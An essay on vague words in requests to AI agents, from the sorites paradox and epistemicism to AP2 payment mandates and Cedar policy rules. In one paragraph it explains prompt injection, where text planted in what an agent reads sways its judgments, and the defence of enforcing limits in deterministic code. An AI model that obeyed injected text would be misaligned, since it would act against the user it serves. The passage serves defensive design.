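# Vague words and soft preferences in requests to AI systems, and how far they can be formally specified

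## What a vague request asks for, and what can be checked

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching for flights, sending messages or editing code. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which is full of words without exact boundaries, as in "Book the cheapest reasonable flight" or "Arrange the meeting, but don't bother them." A human assistant can usually handle both requests, but a computer can check a plan only against conditions that someone has stated exactly, and neither request includes any.

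The difficulty is much older than AI. Greek philosophers were arguing about vague words in the fourth century BC, and systems engineers keep lists of words to avoid in requirements. AI agents make the problem more pressing because they act on requests, sometimes before anyone has looked at the plan. Lahiri (2026), writing about software in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Travel planning has the same gap. According to *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), human travel agents infer their clients' unstated needs, while AI tools expect precise statements and offer little support for "vague or evolving needs".

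The *intent* behind a request is what the user wants from it, including what they left unsaid. A *specification* is a statement of conditions exact enough for a machine to decide whether a plan meets them. *Formalization* is the translation of a request into a specification, or the result of that translation. A *solver* is a program that finds a plan meeting given constraints, or the best such plan, or proves that none exists. An acceptable plan must meet every *hard constraint*, but it may break a *soft constraint* and take a penalty or a lower rank. For someone flying to a wedding, landing before the ceremony is a hard constraint and an aisle seat is a soft one.

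### The two requests, word by word

"Cheapest" is the exact word in the first request, but only once someone has settled which flights are candidates and whether the price includes extras such as a suitcase or the taxi from an airport sixty miles out of town. A program can then compare the prices on a closed list of flights. Superlatives are harder to check in other settings. NASA's requirements checklist classes "minimize" as unverifiable, along with "fast" and "adequate". This makes sense for open-ended design, where nobody can show that no cheaper design exists.

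The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) from INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, lists "reasonable" among the vague adjectives to avoid. A word is *vague* if it has *borderline cases*, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. For many trips, a three-hour journey is clearly reasonable, a fifteen-hour one clearly is not, and a seven-hour one is borderline. "Reasonable" also leaves open which features matter. A reasonable flight might be one that is short, one with no change of plane, or one that does not leave at five in the morning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as multidimensionality: with a word like "good" or "intelligent", people must choose the relevant qualities and weigh them against each other before applying any threshold.

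In the second request, "them" is *ambiguous* because it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be exact. It could mean the people invited, their assistants, or the clients the user mentioned a message earlier. Each of these meanings gives a list of names, which a program can check. INCOSE has a rule against pronouns because of this ambiguity, and NASA's checklist includes an item against indefinite pronouns.

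The remaining phrase, "don't bother", is vague. One calendar invitation bothers hardly anyone and a phone call at three in the morning bothers nearly everyone, but a second reminder email is a borderline case. The user presumably means something weaker than the strictest reading, "send them nothing", because that would forbid the invitation itself.

The "don't" makes the request harder to check, and both INCOSE and NASA tell writers to state requirements positively. One sent invitation shows that an agent invited somebody, but showing that it never bothered anybody takes a complete record of what it sent. Such a record is feasible if all the agent's messages pass through one log. Exceptions are harder to specify. If the meeting room floods an hour before the start, the user wants the agent to ring everyone at once, but nobody thinks to write that down beforehand. INCOSE asks writers to state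 explicitly when a condition applies, and a careful user could add "except in an emergency", but "emergency" is also vague.

### Vagueness and its neighbours

Vagueness is easy to confuse with other defects, which need different repairs. Lahiri gives an example of pure ambiguity in which a user asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result may be 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number kept, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. The request has two exact readings and no borderline cases, so asking the user one question is enough to choose between them.

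A clarifying question cannot settle a borderline case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry. A user who explains "by 'them' I meant the clients" selects a meaning the word already had, but one who explains "by 'reasonable' I meant at most seven hours" goes beyond the word's meaning, because "reasonable" has no sense with a sharp cutoff at seven hours. The user is sharpening the word for the purpose at hand. The entry adds that people judge such sharpened versions by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage they preserve, since nobody can establish that one of them is true. The user may have had seven hours in mind before being asked, in which case the number was part of the intent and the word conveyed it poorly. Often, though, there was no number, and the user decides on one when the agent asks.

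The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity. On its account, "tall" has many precise readings that lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", whereas the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. This is partly a dispute over labels, since both encyclopedias accept that one can make a vague word exact in many ways. Under either label, the cases differ in practice. A user who writes "them" usually knows which of a few possible referents was meant, but "reasonable" could mean any of hundreds of neighbouring limits, and the user usually has no memory of choosing one.

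Missing information is a separate problem from vagueness. "Book the cheapest reasonable flight" contains no destination and no date. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for agents, separates requests that allow several valid interpretations from requests that lack critical information and are unsolvable without it. The missing information may be exact. In the travel bookings of *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents and users work together, the simulated user has a preferred airline or class of car but does not mention it at first, and the agent has to find it out through conversation. Engineers often call missing information "vague" too. *ClarifySTL* (2026), a system that translates requirements into a logic of signals over time, has a "vagueness detector" that looks both for words like "soon" and for time limits that the writer left out. A question can recover an omitted limit if the writer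 knows it, but a writer who says "soon" may have no exact limit in mind.

Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish details that a speaker cares about but leaves to context from details that the speaker doesn't care about, as in "use any reasonable color scheme", which can be left out without harm. They also describe preferences that people discover only when they see a result they dislike. Their formal model represents a task as a set of explicit and implicit constraints, each a function that returns 1 for an output that satisfies it and 0 for one that does not. The acceptable outputs are those that satisfy every constraint. This model handles unstated wishes well, but it does not fit borderline cases, because there is no agreed 0 or 1 for the function to return.

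Vagueness is also different from dependence on context. A reasonable journey time from London to Paris is different from one from London to Tokyo, just as a height that is tall in one population is average in another. According to the Stanford entry, fixing the context removes this source of variation but leaves borderline cases, since some people are borderline tall even for an eighteenth-century Frenchman. Similarly, knowing the route, the traveller and the purpose of the trip narrows the doubtful range of journey times but does not eliminate it.

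### Four flights

Suppose a search for the first request returns four flights, all on the right day and between the right cities, and the user cares only about price and journey time.

| Flight | Price | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| A | £60 | 15 hours |
| B | £110 | 6 hours |
| C | £150 | 3 hours |
| D | £290 | 3 hours |

Suppose also that the longest reasonable journey lies somewhere from 5 to 10 hours. Five hours or less is clearly reasonable, more than ten clearly is not, and the stretch between is borderline. (Real usage is untidier. The Stanford entry notes that it is usually unclear where the unclear cases begin, so the 5 and the 10 are themselves simplifications.)

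To turn the request into a specification, someone has to choose a *cutoff*, a value at which the word is taken to stop applying. Flight A fails at every cutoff in the range, and flight D is never the best choice because C takes the same time and costs £140 less. That leaves B and C. With a cutoff below 6 hours, B is excluded and C is the cheapest remaining flight, at £150. With a cutoff of 6 hours or more, B qualifies and is the cheapest, at £110. Raising the cutoff from 5 hours 59 minutes to 6 hours therefore saves the user £40 but adds three hours to the journey. Changes within the range that don't cross 6 hours make no difference, so cutoffs of 7 and 9 hours lead to the same booking.

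It would help if the word itself favoured one minute over its neighbours. An old argument, the *sorites paradox*, shows why it does not seem to. The name comes from the Greek for "heap", and the usual version adds grains of wheat one at a time. With journey times it runs as follows:

1. A journey of 180 minutes is reasonable.
2. If a journey of 180 minutes is reasonable, so is one of 181 minutes.
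3. If a journey of 181 minutes is reasonable, so is one of 182 minutes.
4. The same holds for each further minute, up to: if a journey of 899 minutes is reasonable, so is one of 900 minutes.
5. Therefore a journey of 900 minutes is reasonable.

Nine hundred minutes is fifteen hours, the length of flight A. The first premise is true and the conclusion is false, yet each of the 720 steps uses only a basic rule of logic, which goes from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry lists what any argument of this form needs: an ordered series of values, a very small difference between neighbours, and a word that is true of the first value and false of the last. The argument relies on a feature philosophers call *tolerance*, meaning that a difference too small to matter cannot turn something reasonable into something unreasonable.

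The obvious way out is to reject one of the conditional premises. In classical logic, this means accepting that some journey is reasonable while a journey one minute longer is not. Hardly any traveller would admit to such an exact cutoff. The same entry describes a version called the forced march, in which a questioner leads a competent speaker through the series step by step. An agent that tried to find the user's limit by asking "Would 181 minutes be all right? And 182?" would be running a forced march. The user would have to stop somewhere, but could give no good reason for not stopping a minute earlier. Philosophers disagree about whether a hidden boundary exists anyway. Either way, a person writing a specification has the same problem, because the machine needs a number and the word does not supply one.

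### Meeting a specification and meeting an intent

Once someone has chosen a cutoff *t*, the request becomes a condition that a program can check. Flight *p* meets the specification if and only if

- time(*p*) ≤ *t*, and
- price(*p*) ≤ price(*q*) for every flight *q* on the list with time(*q*) ≤ *t*.

If *t* is 7 hours, flight B meets the first condition because it takes 6 hours. It meets the second because the only other flights within the limit, C and D, cost more. These two checks are a complete proof that B meets the specification, as long as the listed prices and times are right. The same method works for plans with thousands of parts, which no person could check by hand.

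The proof does not touch the number 7. Had someone typed 5, an equally rigorous proof would have supported flight C. Nor does it bear on whether the user minds night flights, because the specification contains nothing about them. Engineers have a standard pair of words for the two questions. In NASA's usage, *verification* gives proof that a product complies with its requirements, and *validation* shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose and meets the expectations of the customer. NASA puts the difference as two questions: ["Was the end product realized right?"]

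 for verification, and "Was the right end product realized?" for validation. A formal check answers the first. Whether anything can answer the second for a specification is a separate problem, and Lahiri holds that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

Users can't always say what they want. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, reports that when its author asks clients whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, they have never thought about the situation. The essay argues that "even Claude can't tell us what to want," though proofs may soon be easy to produce.

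In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the two kinds of success can be. They note that people state most preferences as strict rules but would readily trade many of them away. For example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would happily eat at one rated 3.3 if it cost less than half as much. The researchers paired each of 88 travel requests with a simulated user who had hidden preferences, including one trade-off that the request ruled out. When two language models planned from the original specification, the user accepted the plan in 12% of cases with one model and 14% with the other. Adding the one missing trade-off to the specification raised acceptance to 55% and 47%.

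They kept only requests for which they could verify such a trade-off, so the results measure the effect of missing a trade-off but are little evidence of how often real travellers have one. The simulated users were fairly realistic. In a study with 20 people, the majority choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other. The original specifications excluded nearly all the plans that the user would have accepted, and most of the plans they allowed were ones the user would not have accepted.

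Even a well-chosen cutoff can miss part of the intent, as the flights example shows. Six hours may be reasonable if it saves £40 but not if it saves £5, and a limit on time alone can't express that. The part of the intent that a specification fails to capture is the *remainder*.

Several fields offer ways of dealing with flight B:

- In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, the usual course is to replace the vague word with a limit that the user approves.
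- Others treat the boundary as an unknown quantity and estimate it from evidence about how people use the word.
- A more cautious proposal from the philosophy of vagueness accepts a claim about a plan only if it holds on every *acceptable reading*, meaning every way of making the word exact that fits its clear cases.
- Fuzzy logicians give up the yes-or-no answer and let a six-hour journey be reasonable to some degree between 0 and 1.
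- Work on preference logic and constraint solving starts from comparisons between outcomes, or from hard and soft constraints, and has a solver look for the best plan available.
- Lawyers keep "reasonable" in the rule and leave it to someone to judge each case.

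## Replacing vague words with limits the user approves

Engineers usually handle a vague word by replacing it with an exact limit. In the strict version of this approach, an agent acts only on exact limits that the user has seen and approved. For example, the agent proposes "at most 7 hours" in place of "reasonable", and once the user confirms it, nobody has to interpret "reasonable".

Once the limit is fixed, anyone with the list of four flights and the number 7 can work out that the agent will book flight B, and any correct program will select the same flight. The booking is also easy to audit, because an outsider can repeat the check months later from the recorded limit and the flight times, without asking what the user or the agent intended.

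Exact limits also hold when the agent goes wrong. An agent that reads web pages is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which somebody plants text that the agent's language model mistakes for an instruction. Planted text can change a language model's decision about what counts as reasonable, but it can't change the result of comparing two numbers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, relies on this. Its designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and have ordinary code check the limits. This keeps the worst-case loss "strictly bounded", however badly the model chooses.

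Defenders also say that exact limits settle who is liable for a mistake. Writing for Mastercard, Fourez (2026) argues in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that a click on "buy" used to show every party what the customer had chosen, and that delegation removes this sign. A signed record of the limits would restore it. Version 0.1 of AP2 includes some example cases. If the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the basket, the signed basket shows both the wrong item and the approval. If the agent buys something outside the signed limits while the user is away, comparing the limits with the purchase shows the breach.

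This is good evidence of what the user authorised, but it doesn't determine who pays. The table of cases in version 0.1 is a non-binding guide, because each payment network writes its own liability rules. Version 0.2 doesn't cover the details of dispute resolution.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 records the user's authority in *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may do. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Either can be *closed*, meaning tied to one particular purchase, or *open*, meaning that it holds constraints which a later purchase must meet. A user who is present at the checkout simply approves the closed mandates. For a purchase in the user's absence, the process has five steps:

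1. The agent drafts the constraints from its conversation with the user.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen with no language model behind it, shows the constraints to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs the open mandates.
3. The agent shops alone. When it has filled a basket, the merchant signs a statement of the contents and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket and presents them together with the open ones.
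5. The merchant checks the basket against the checkout constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment against the payment constraints. If any constraint fails, the purchase does not go through.

Step 5 must run in deterministic code, even at a merchant whose other systems use a language model. In step 1, the agent turns "reasonable" into a number, and AP2 leaves the method entirely to the agent. Testing whether the draft is faithful to the request is a separate problem.

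AP2's *Checkout Mandate* page defines two types of constraint, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines eight.

| Constraint | The purchase passes if |
|---|---|
| **Checkout** | |
| Allowed merchants | the merchant is on the list |
| Line items | the basket holds the required quantity of items whose IDs are on the list, and nothing else |
| **Payment** | |
| Agent recurrence | enough time has passed since the last payment (a month, say) and the number of payments is within the maximum |
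| Allowed payees | the payee is on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | the card or account is on the list |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | the company that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
| Amount range | the currency matches and the amount lies between the minimum and the maximum |
| Budget | this payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate comes to no more than the maximum |
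| Reference | the payment belongs to the Checkout Mandate that the constraint identifies |
| Execution date | the payment date falls within the window |

Each of these tests looks something up in a list, compares numbers or dates, or matches two codes. None of them has borderline cases.

### Two tickets close to the stage

An example request in AP2's documentation is partly vague. The user wants two concert tickets "as soon as they become available" and "close to the main stage", and will spend at most $1000.

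| Part of the request | Constraint |
|---|---|
| two | quantities in the line-items constraint |
| tickets to this concert | item IDs in the line-items constraint |
| at most $1000 | amount range, with a maximum of 100,000 cents |
| as soon as they become available | none (an execution-date window can rule out late payments, but can't make the agent prompt) |
| close to the main stage | none |

AP2 has no constraint for distance, or for quality of any kind, so the agent can express closeness only by listing seats. If the venue gives every seat its own ID, the agent can list all the seats in the first ten rows as acceptable items. A basket then passes if its seats are in row 4 and fails if they are in row 30.

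This works, but it replaces "close" with a cutoff at row 10, which the agent's language model probably chose. The user may have to approve several hundred seat IDs. The agent also needs those IDs before the sale opens, and if the venue later adds seats beside the stage, the mandate excludes them. All the listed seats count equally, so an agent can buy row 10 when row 1 costs the same and still meet every constraint.

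The two people presumably want to sit together, but a single mandate can't express that in general because the merchant checks each ticket separately against a list of acceptable seats. If seats 12 to 20 are acceptable for both tickets, seats 12 and 20 pass even though they aren't together. The user could name one particular pair, but a mandate can express "any two neighbouring seats in the first ten rows" only if the venue sells pairs as single items.

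The constraints can't fully express the flight request either. None covers journey time, so the agent has to apply the 7-hour cutoff itself and list flights B and C by their IDs. "Cheapest", the precise word in the request, also has no field, because none of the ten constraints compares a purchase with the alternatives. With a maximum price of £150, buying either flight would pass. A maximum of £110 would force the agent to buy flight B, but the purchase would fail if the fare rose by a pound.

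### Calling the user back

For a request like "close to the main stage", AP2 lets the merchant bring the user back into the transaction. In version 0.1's ticket example, the merchant finds three kinds of seating that fit the request, can't tell which one the user wants, and asks to show them all three. The user picks one and signs for it. Version 0.2 keeps this option for merchants who are unsure they can meet the user's needs, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product. The merchant returns an error called `unresolved_constraint`, and the user approves the closed mandates directly.

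This handles a borderline case well, since the user chooses between real seats and never has to define "close". But it gives up some of the benefit of delegating, and tickets for a popular concert may sell out before the user answers. The merchant decides when to ask. In version 0.1, the merchant could instead sell the user the cheapest tickets that fit, and was expected to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. This leaves the merchant, who has an interest in completing the sale, to interpret "close".

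Version 0.1 also gave merchants the user's wording. A sample mandate in the early AP2 documents contains the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and leaves the fields for merchants and product codes empty. Version 0.2 mandates have no field for such a description. This fits the protocol's principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", because no program can verify "cool". But in a dispute over bad seats, the mandates would show the list of seats and not the words "close to the main stage".

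Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, makes the same distinction more explicitly. Software verifies the amount, the payee and the merchant at the time of purchase, while the product's name, brand, colour and size are included as "informational context". Both companies have contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, explains that AP2 defines how users express their consent and Verifiable Intent defines how others can prove it.

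Colour and size are fairly precise, and a shoe size is as exact as a price, but they go unenforced because they sit in descriptive fields. A user can get around this when each variant has its own product code. In one of AP2's examples, a shoe's ID includes its colour, gold, and its size, women's 9, so a list containing only that ID fixes both. Fourez mentions buying "a specific item in the right size" as something people might delegate, and the product code would make the size binding.

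### Turning an agent's instructions into rules

Companies that deploy agents have a version of the same problem, because they write long instructions in ordinary language. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a pipeline that translates such instructions into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules that permit or forbid an action. It works as follows:

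1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the actions and data that a rule may mention.
2. A language model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and any policy documents.
3. A "hard critic", made of ordinary software, looks for syntax errors, violations of the schema, rules that have no effect, and rules that conflict.
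4. A "soft critic", made of language models, compares the rules with the original text.
5. The drafting model revises the rules in response to both critics, and the loop repeats until the rules are good enough.

While the agent works, a separate program tests each of its actions against the finished rules and blocks any that they forbid.

Mondl and colleagues tried this on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in which agents read and update medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one that an earlier team had written for it. That team counted 88 rules in its policy and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a language model copy some rules from the earlier team's software, added these to their own Cedar rules, and replayed recorded runs through the full set.

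The Cedar rules block some actions that the 23 rules allow. In runs where the earlier team's safeguards had prevented every violation of the 23 rules, Cedar blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on tasks designed to provoke violations. But when the agent used its original, unwrapped tools, Cedar blocked only 30% of the ordinary runs, while the earlier team had counted 39% as unsafe.

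A high blocking rate doesn't show that the rules judge actions correctly. Across the three versions of the ordinary tasks, 259 runs included an attempt to change a record, and Cedar blocked 253 of them. The researchers present this as a strength, but the tasks were benign, and an agent can do little useful work if the rules stop nearly every change. Some of the blocking occurred because the runs were replayed from recordings. The policy requires the user to confirm each change, and a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. The two rules about confirmation fired 416 times each, more than any others. The study measured coverage, not usefulness, and the researchers warn that overly narrow rules lead developers to switch protection off.

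Exact limits can combine badly. The policy allows an agent to mark an order "stat", meaning immediate, only if the user asked for urgency, and a Cedar rule enforces this. Another rule, copied from the earlier team's software, forbids every priority except "stat". Together, the rules block any order that states a priority unless the user asked for urgency. A check for contradictions can miss this problem because the two rules don't strictly contradict each other.

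Much of the policy stayed in English. The appendix divides it into 56 points, and the Cedar rules cover 17. The paper gives no matching figure out of the 88 rules, so its claim to cover "substantially more" than the earlier 23 is hard to check. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules, including those on clinical reasoning and on how the agent presents itself. The omitted points include instructions to use tools only as needed, to summarise private information, and not to fill in details that the user left out. The researchers call such points "classifier-shaped", meaning that something would have to judge the content of the agent's text or behaviour.

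"Retrieve only what's needed" became a rule that forbids any request for more than 50 records at a time. The number 50 does not appear in the policy. According to a comment in the code, legitimate requests in the recordings typically asked for 10 or fewer records, so 50 left plenty of room. The rule fired 139 times. It would block a doctor's agent that needs 51 records but allow one to fetch 50 it doesn't need. The pipeline has no step in which the hospital approves the limit, although Cedar is readable enough that an engineer could find and question it.

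### Arbitrary cutoffs

One objection to the number 50 is that the exact limit is arbitrary. In the flight example, lowering the limit from 6 hours to 5 hours 59 minutes makes the traveller pay £40 more to save three hours, which they may not want at that price. The user may have no view about the extra minute, so the £40 difference depends on a choice that nobody can justify.

Defenders can accept that the number is arbitrary but deny that this matters, since a sharpened word only has to be useful. Lawmakers also sharpen words when they set a speed limit instead of banning unreasonable speed. Any agent that chooses between flights B and C also applies some limit, whether or not it is stated. If a language model chooses without a stated limit, its choice would still flip at some journey time, but the user never sees that time and can't correct it.

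I find this a good answer to the complaint that the line is arbitrary, but it

 works only if the user really considered the number. Someone who accepts 7 hours when the agent suggests it might have accepted 5 just as readily.

A better reply is to ask about the flights themselves. The agent can work out that the cutoff matters only at six hours and ask whether the user prefers six hours for £110 or three hours for £150. This is AP2's procedure when the user is present, and it needs no cutoff between the two flights. The agent must know the options in advance, so the procedure is less useful to someone waiting for tickets not yet on sale.

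### Unread approvals and missing fields

This position depends heavily on the user's approval, and people often approve things without reading them. AP2 requires the trusted surface to obtain "informed" consent, but a fingerprint shows only that the user was there and agreed. Few people would read several hundred seat IDs. The screen could show "rows 1 to 10" instead, but then the user is approving a summary, and someone has to check that it matches the list. A careless approval can also leave the user worse off in a dispute, as with the blue shoes, because the signature is evidence that they accepted the mistake.

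The defenders' best reply is that a limit protects even a user who never read it. For example, a $1000 maximum still stops a $5000 purchase. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which shortens the time in which a careless approval can do harm. This reply is convincing for money, where a rough maximum prevents the worst outcomes, but less convincing for closeness to the stage, where a badly chosen list can lead to a bad purchase that stays within every limit.

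The remaining objection is that anything without a field is left out, as journey time, neighbouring seats and "cheapest" all were. Fields can be added, since AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a data format and an evaluation algorithm. *Verifiable Intent — environment Constraint Family* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) proposes constraints on the state of the world at the time of purchase. Under the existing types, an agent can hold a valid mandate to buy shares while trading in them is halted. The proposed constraints would require a signed statement from an outside party that, for example, the market is open. The *verification* family draft (2026) would apply the same kind of check to probabilistic conditions.

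New fields would help with much of what was lost in the examples. A venue could publish each seat's distance from the stage, and a constraint could set a maximum in metres. Someone would still have to choose that maximum, because the evaluation algorithm requires a number. Merchants would also have to update their software before they could accept a mandate with a new field, since they must treat any constraint their software does not recognise as failed. That rule is a sensible safeguard for conditions included in the mandate, but it does not protect a wish that the agent left out in step 1, because the purchase then passes every check.

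## Treating the boundary as unknown and estimating it

When a user approves a 7-hour limit, the number may reflect the agent's suggestion more than what the user wanted. Another approach treats the length of the longest reasonable journey as fixed but unknown, and estimates how probable each value is. The agent can then pick a flight that is probably within the limit without deciding exactly what the limit is.

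### A boundary that nobody can know

*Epistemicism* is the view that vague words have exact but hidden boundaries. Its best-known defence is Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994). On this view, some exact number of minutes is the longest reasonable time for a given trip, and one more minute is unreasonable. Exactly one step of the sorites argument is therefore false, though nobody can tell which.

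This view is attractive because it requires no change to the rules of classical logic. Flight B either is reasonable or isn't. In an essay for general readers, Williamson (2016) writes, "Vagueness isn't a problem about logic; it's a problem about knowledge." The view would suit people who write specifications, because most solvers also assume that a plan either meets a condition or doesn't.

Wright (1995) says in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that anyone who believes in hidden cutoffs must explain both why we should think they exist and why we can't find them. Williamson's *margin-for-error* argument addresses the second question. It starts from the idea that a correct guess isn't knowledge if it was lucky.

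1. The cutoff for "reasonable" depends on how a whole community uses the word.
2. People could easily have used the word slightly differently without noticing, and the cutoff would then have been slightly different.
3. Suppose the cutoff is 431 minutes and a traveller calls a 430-minute journey reasonable. The traveller is right.
4. With slightly stricter usage, the cutoff might have been 428 minutes. The traveller would have said the same thing just as confidently, and been wrong.
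5. The traveller was therefore right partly by luck, and didn't know that the journey was reasonable.

*Can vagueness cut out at any order* explains that a judgement counts as knowledge only if it is true on every interpretation that such a small shift could have produced. "Three hours is reasonable" passes this test easily. A judgement about which minute is the last reasonable one always fails it, so careful thought or further research would not reveal the cutoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williamson compares this to long-term weather forecasting, where tiny causes have effects that nobody can trace.

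The argument has critics even among those who accept its starting point. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that margins for error do not govern all inexact knowledge, because the reasoning fails when the quantity is the same in all the nearby cases. More importantly for the wider debate, Williamson's argument assumes that there is a cutoff and explains only why we would miss it.

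### What could fix the line?

The main objection is that our use of a word could not fix such an exact line. As Weatherson (2003) argues in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, facts about meaning must rest on more basic facts, roughly facts about use, and there don't seem to be enough of those to give "rich" a precise meaning. Travellers agree about three hours and fifteen hours but hesitate in between, and it is hard to see how that hesitation could set the line at 431 minutes rather than 430.

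Williamson replies that the link between use and meaning need not be transparent to us. He also argues that a simple statement is false if nothing makes it true. An epistemicist can therefore accept an opponent's account of when such statements are true and count the rest as false. If the opponent thinks that usage makes "reasonable" true of times up to 5 hours and leaves it unsettled from 5 to 10, the epistemicist would put the cutoff at 5 hours.

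Weatherson shows that this rule fails for vague names. Nobody can say exactly where Kilimanjaro begins, so the mountain has many candidate shapes. For each one, an opponent would call "Kilimanjaro has this shape" unsettled, so the rule would make it false. But an epistemicist believes that the mountain has one of those shapes, so one of the statements must be true.

This leaves Williamson without a working account of how hidden boundaries get their positions, though it doesn't prove that such boundaries are impossible. An agent can set the dispute aside because it needs a different boundary from that of the English word.

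### The word's cutoff and the user's cutoff

Even if English fixed a cutoff, a speaker could have a different one in mind. In *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, MacFarlane (2020) imagines a chemist with a row of test tubes from 10 to 25 centimetres high, who says that some of the tall ones contain acid. She might count only tubes of 24 centimetres or more as tall, or include those of 21. Both are normal uses of "tall", so her assistant can't work out which tubes she means from the meaning of the word alone. MacFarlane also borrows an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, in which a film director asks for "something tall" to balance a shot and means something 14 to 16 feet high.

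Like the assistant, an agent booking a flight needs to know which journeys this user would accept on this trip. That is much easier to investigate than whether 430 minutes is *really* reasonable, which no observation could settle. The agent can show the user a 430-minute flight and see whether they take it.

The difference also affects whether ordinary probability applies. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Stephen Schiffer denies that it applies to vague claims. If someone is borderline old and borderline bald, he thinks we should be as confident that they are both as we are of each separately. Whether or not this is right for the words themselves, it would predict a user's choices poorly. A flight with a doubtful journey time and a doubtful departure time gives the user two possible reasons to refuse, so the user is normally less likely to accept it than a flight with only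 one of these faults.

MacFarlane doubts that speakers usually have an exact limit in mind. If the user settles on a limit only when asked, an 80% chance that it is at least six hours is a forecast of what the user will decide, and the agent can still use it. People may also judge the same journey differently on different days. *Vague judgment* (2017) models this variation by assuming that people perceive magnitudes with some noise and compare them with a personal standard.

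### Inferring a cutoff from what someone says

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman developed a model, published in full in 2017, of how listeners use context to work out the cutoff for *gradable adjectives*. These are words such as "tall" and "heavy", which apply to things according to their position on a scale. The model is *Bayesian*, meaning that it starts with a probability for each possibility, called the *prior*, and revises these probabilities using evidence. It belongs to a family of models, described in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.

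Suppose a friend comes back from a trip and says that the journey was reasonable. The listener knows neither the journey time, *h*, nor the friend's cutoff, *t*. The statement is true if *h* ≤ *t*. The model has three parts:

1. A *literal listener* takes the cutoff as given and rules out every longer journey. For *h* ≤ *t*, the probability of a journey of *h* hours becomes L₀(*h* | "reasonable", *t*) = P(*h*) / P(journey ≤ *t*). For longer journeys it is 0. If the friend makes no comment, it stays at P(*h*).
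2. A *speaker* who knows both *h* and *t* chooses between saying the word and saying nothing. The speaker weighs how much an utterance *u* would help the literal listener against the effort of saying it: S(*u* | *h*, *t*) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(*h* | *u*, *t*) − cost(*u*)]). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a larger α makes the speaker more likely to choose the better option.
3. A *pragmatic listener* hears the word and asks which journey times and cutoffs would have led the speaker to use it: L₁(*h*, *t* | *u*) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*t*) × S(*u* | *h*, *t*).

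The next table shows a worked example for an invented route with five possible journey times. The example assumes that α is 4, that the penalty is 1 for saying "reasonable" and 0 for silence, and that the five cutoffs start out equally likely.

| Hours | Share of journeys on this route | If the cutoff is here, chance that the friend calls a journey within it reasonable | Probability that the cutoff is here, after hearing the word | Probability that a journey this long is reasonable |
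|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| 6 | 20% | 69% | 52% | 75% |
| 9 | 40% | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| 12 | 20% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 15 | 10% | 2% | 5% | 5% |

With a cutoff of 15 hours, every journey on the route would count as reasonable, so the listener would learn nothing from the word and the friend would seldom say it. With a cutoff of 3 hours, the word would be very informative, but few journeys would qualify. The listener therefore infers a cutoff in between, most probably 6 hours.

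The last column shows how the model represents borderline cases. Each candidate cutoff is sharp, but the probability that a journey is reasonable falls gradually with its length because the listener doesn't know which cutoff applies. Borderline journeys are those with middling probabilities. *The Language of Generalization* (2016), which applies a similar model to general statements about kinds and habits, compares this reasoning about an uncertain threshold with Williamson's view. But the calculation doesn't require the English word to have a hidden boundary, since *t* can stand for whatever standard the speaker is using.

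The model also explains why the sorites argument is tempting. A step in the argument fails only if the cutoff falls within that step's minute. In the four-flights example, the cutoff lies between 5 and 10 hours, a range of 300 minutes, and we can assume it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Of the 720 steps, the 420 outside the range are then certain to hold, and each of the other 300 has a 299 in 300 chance of holding. Each step is therefore easy to accept on its own, but the 300 small chances of failure add up to 1, so one step is certain to fail.

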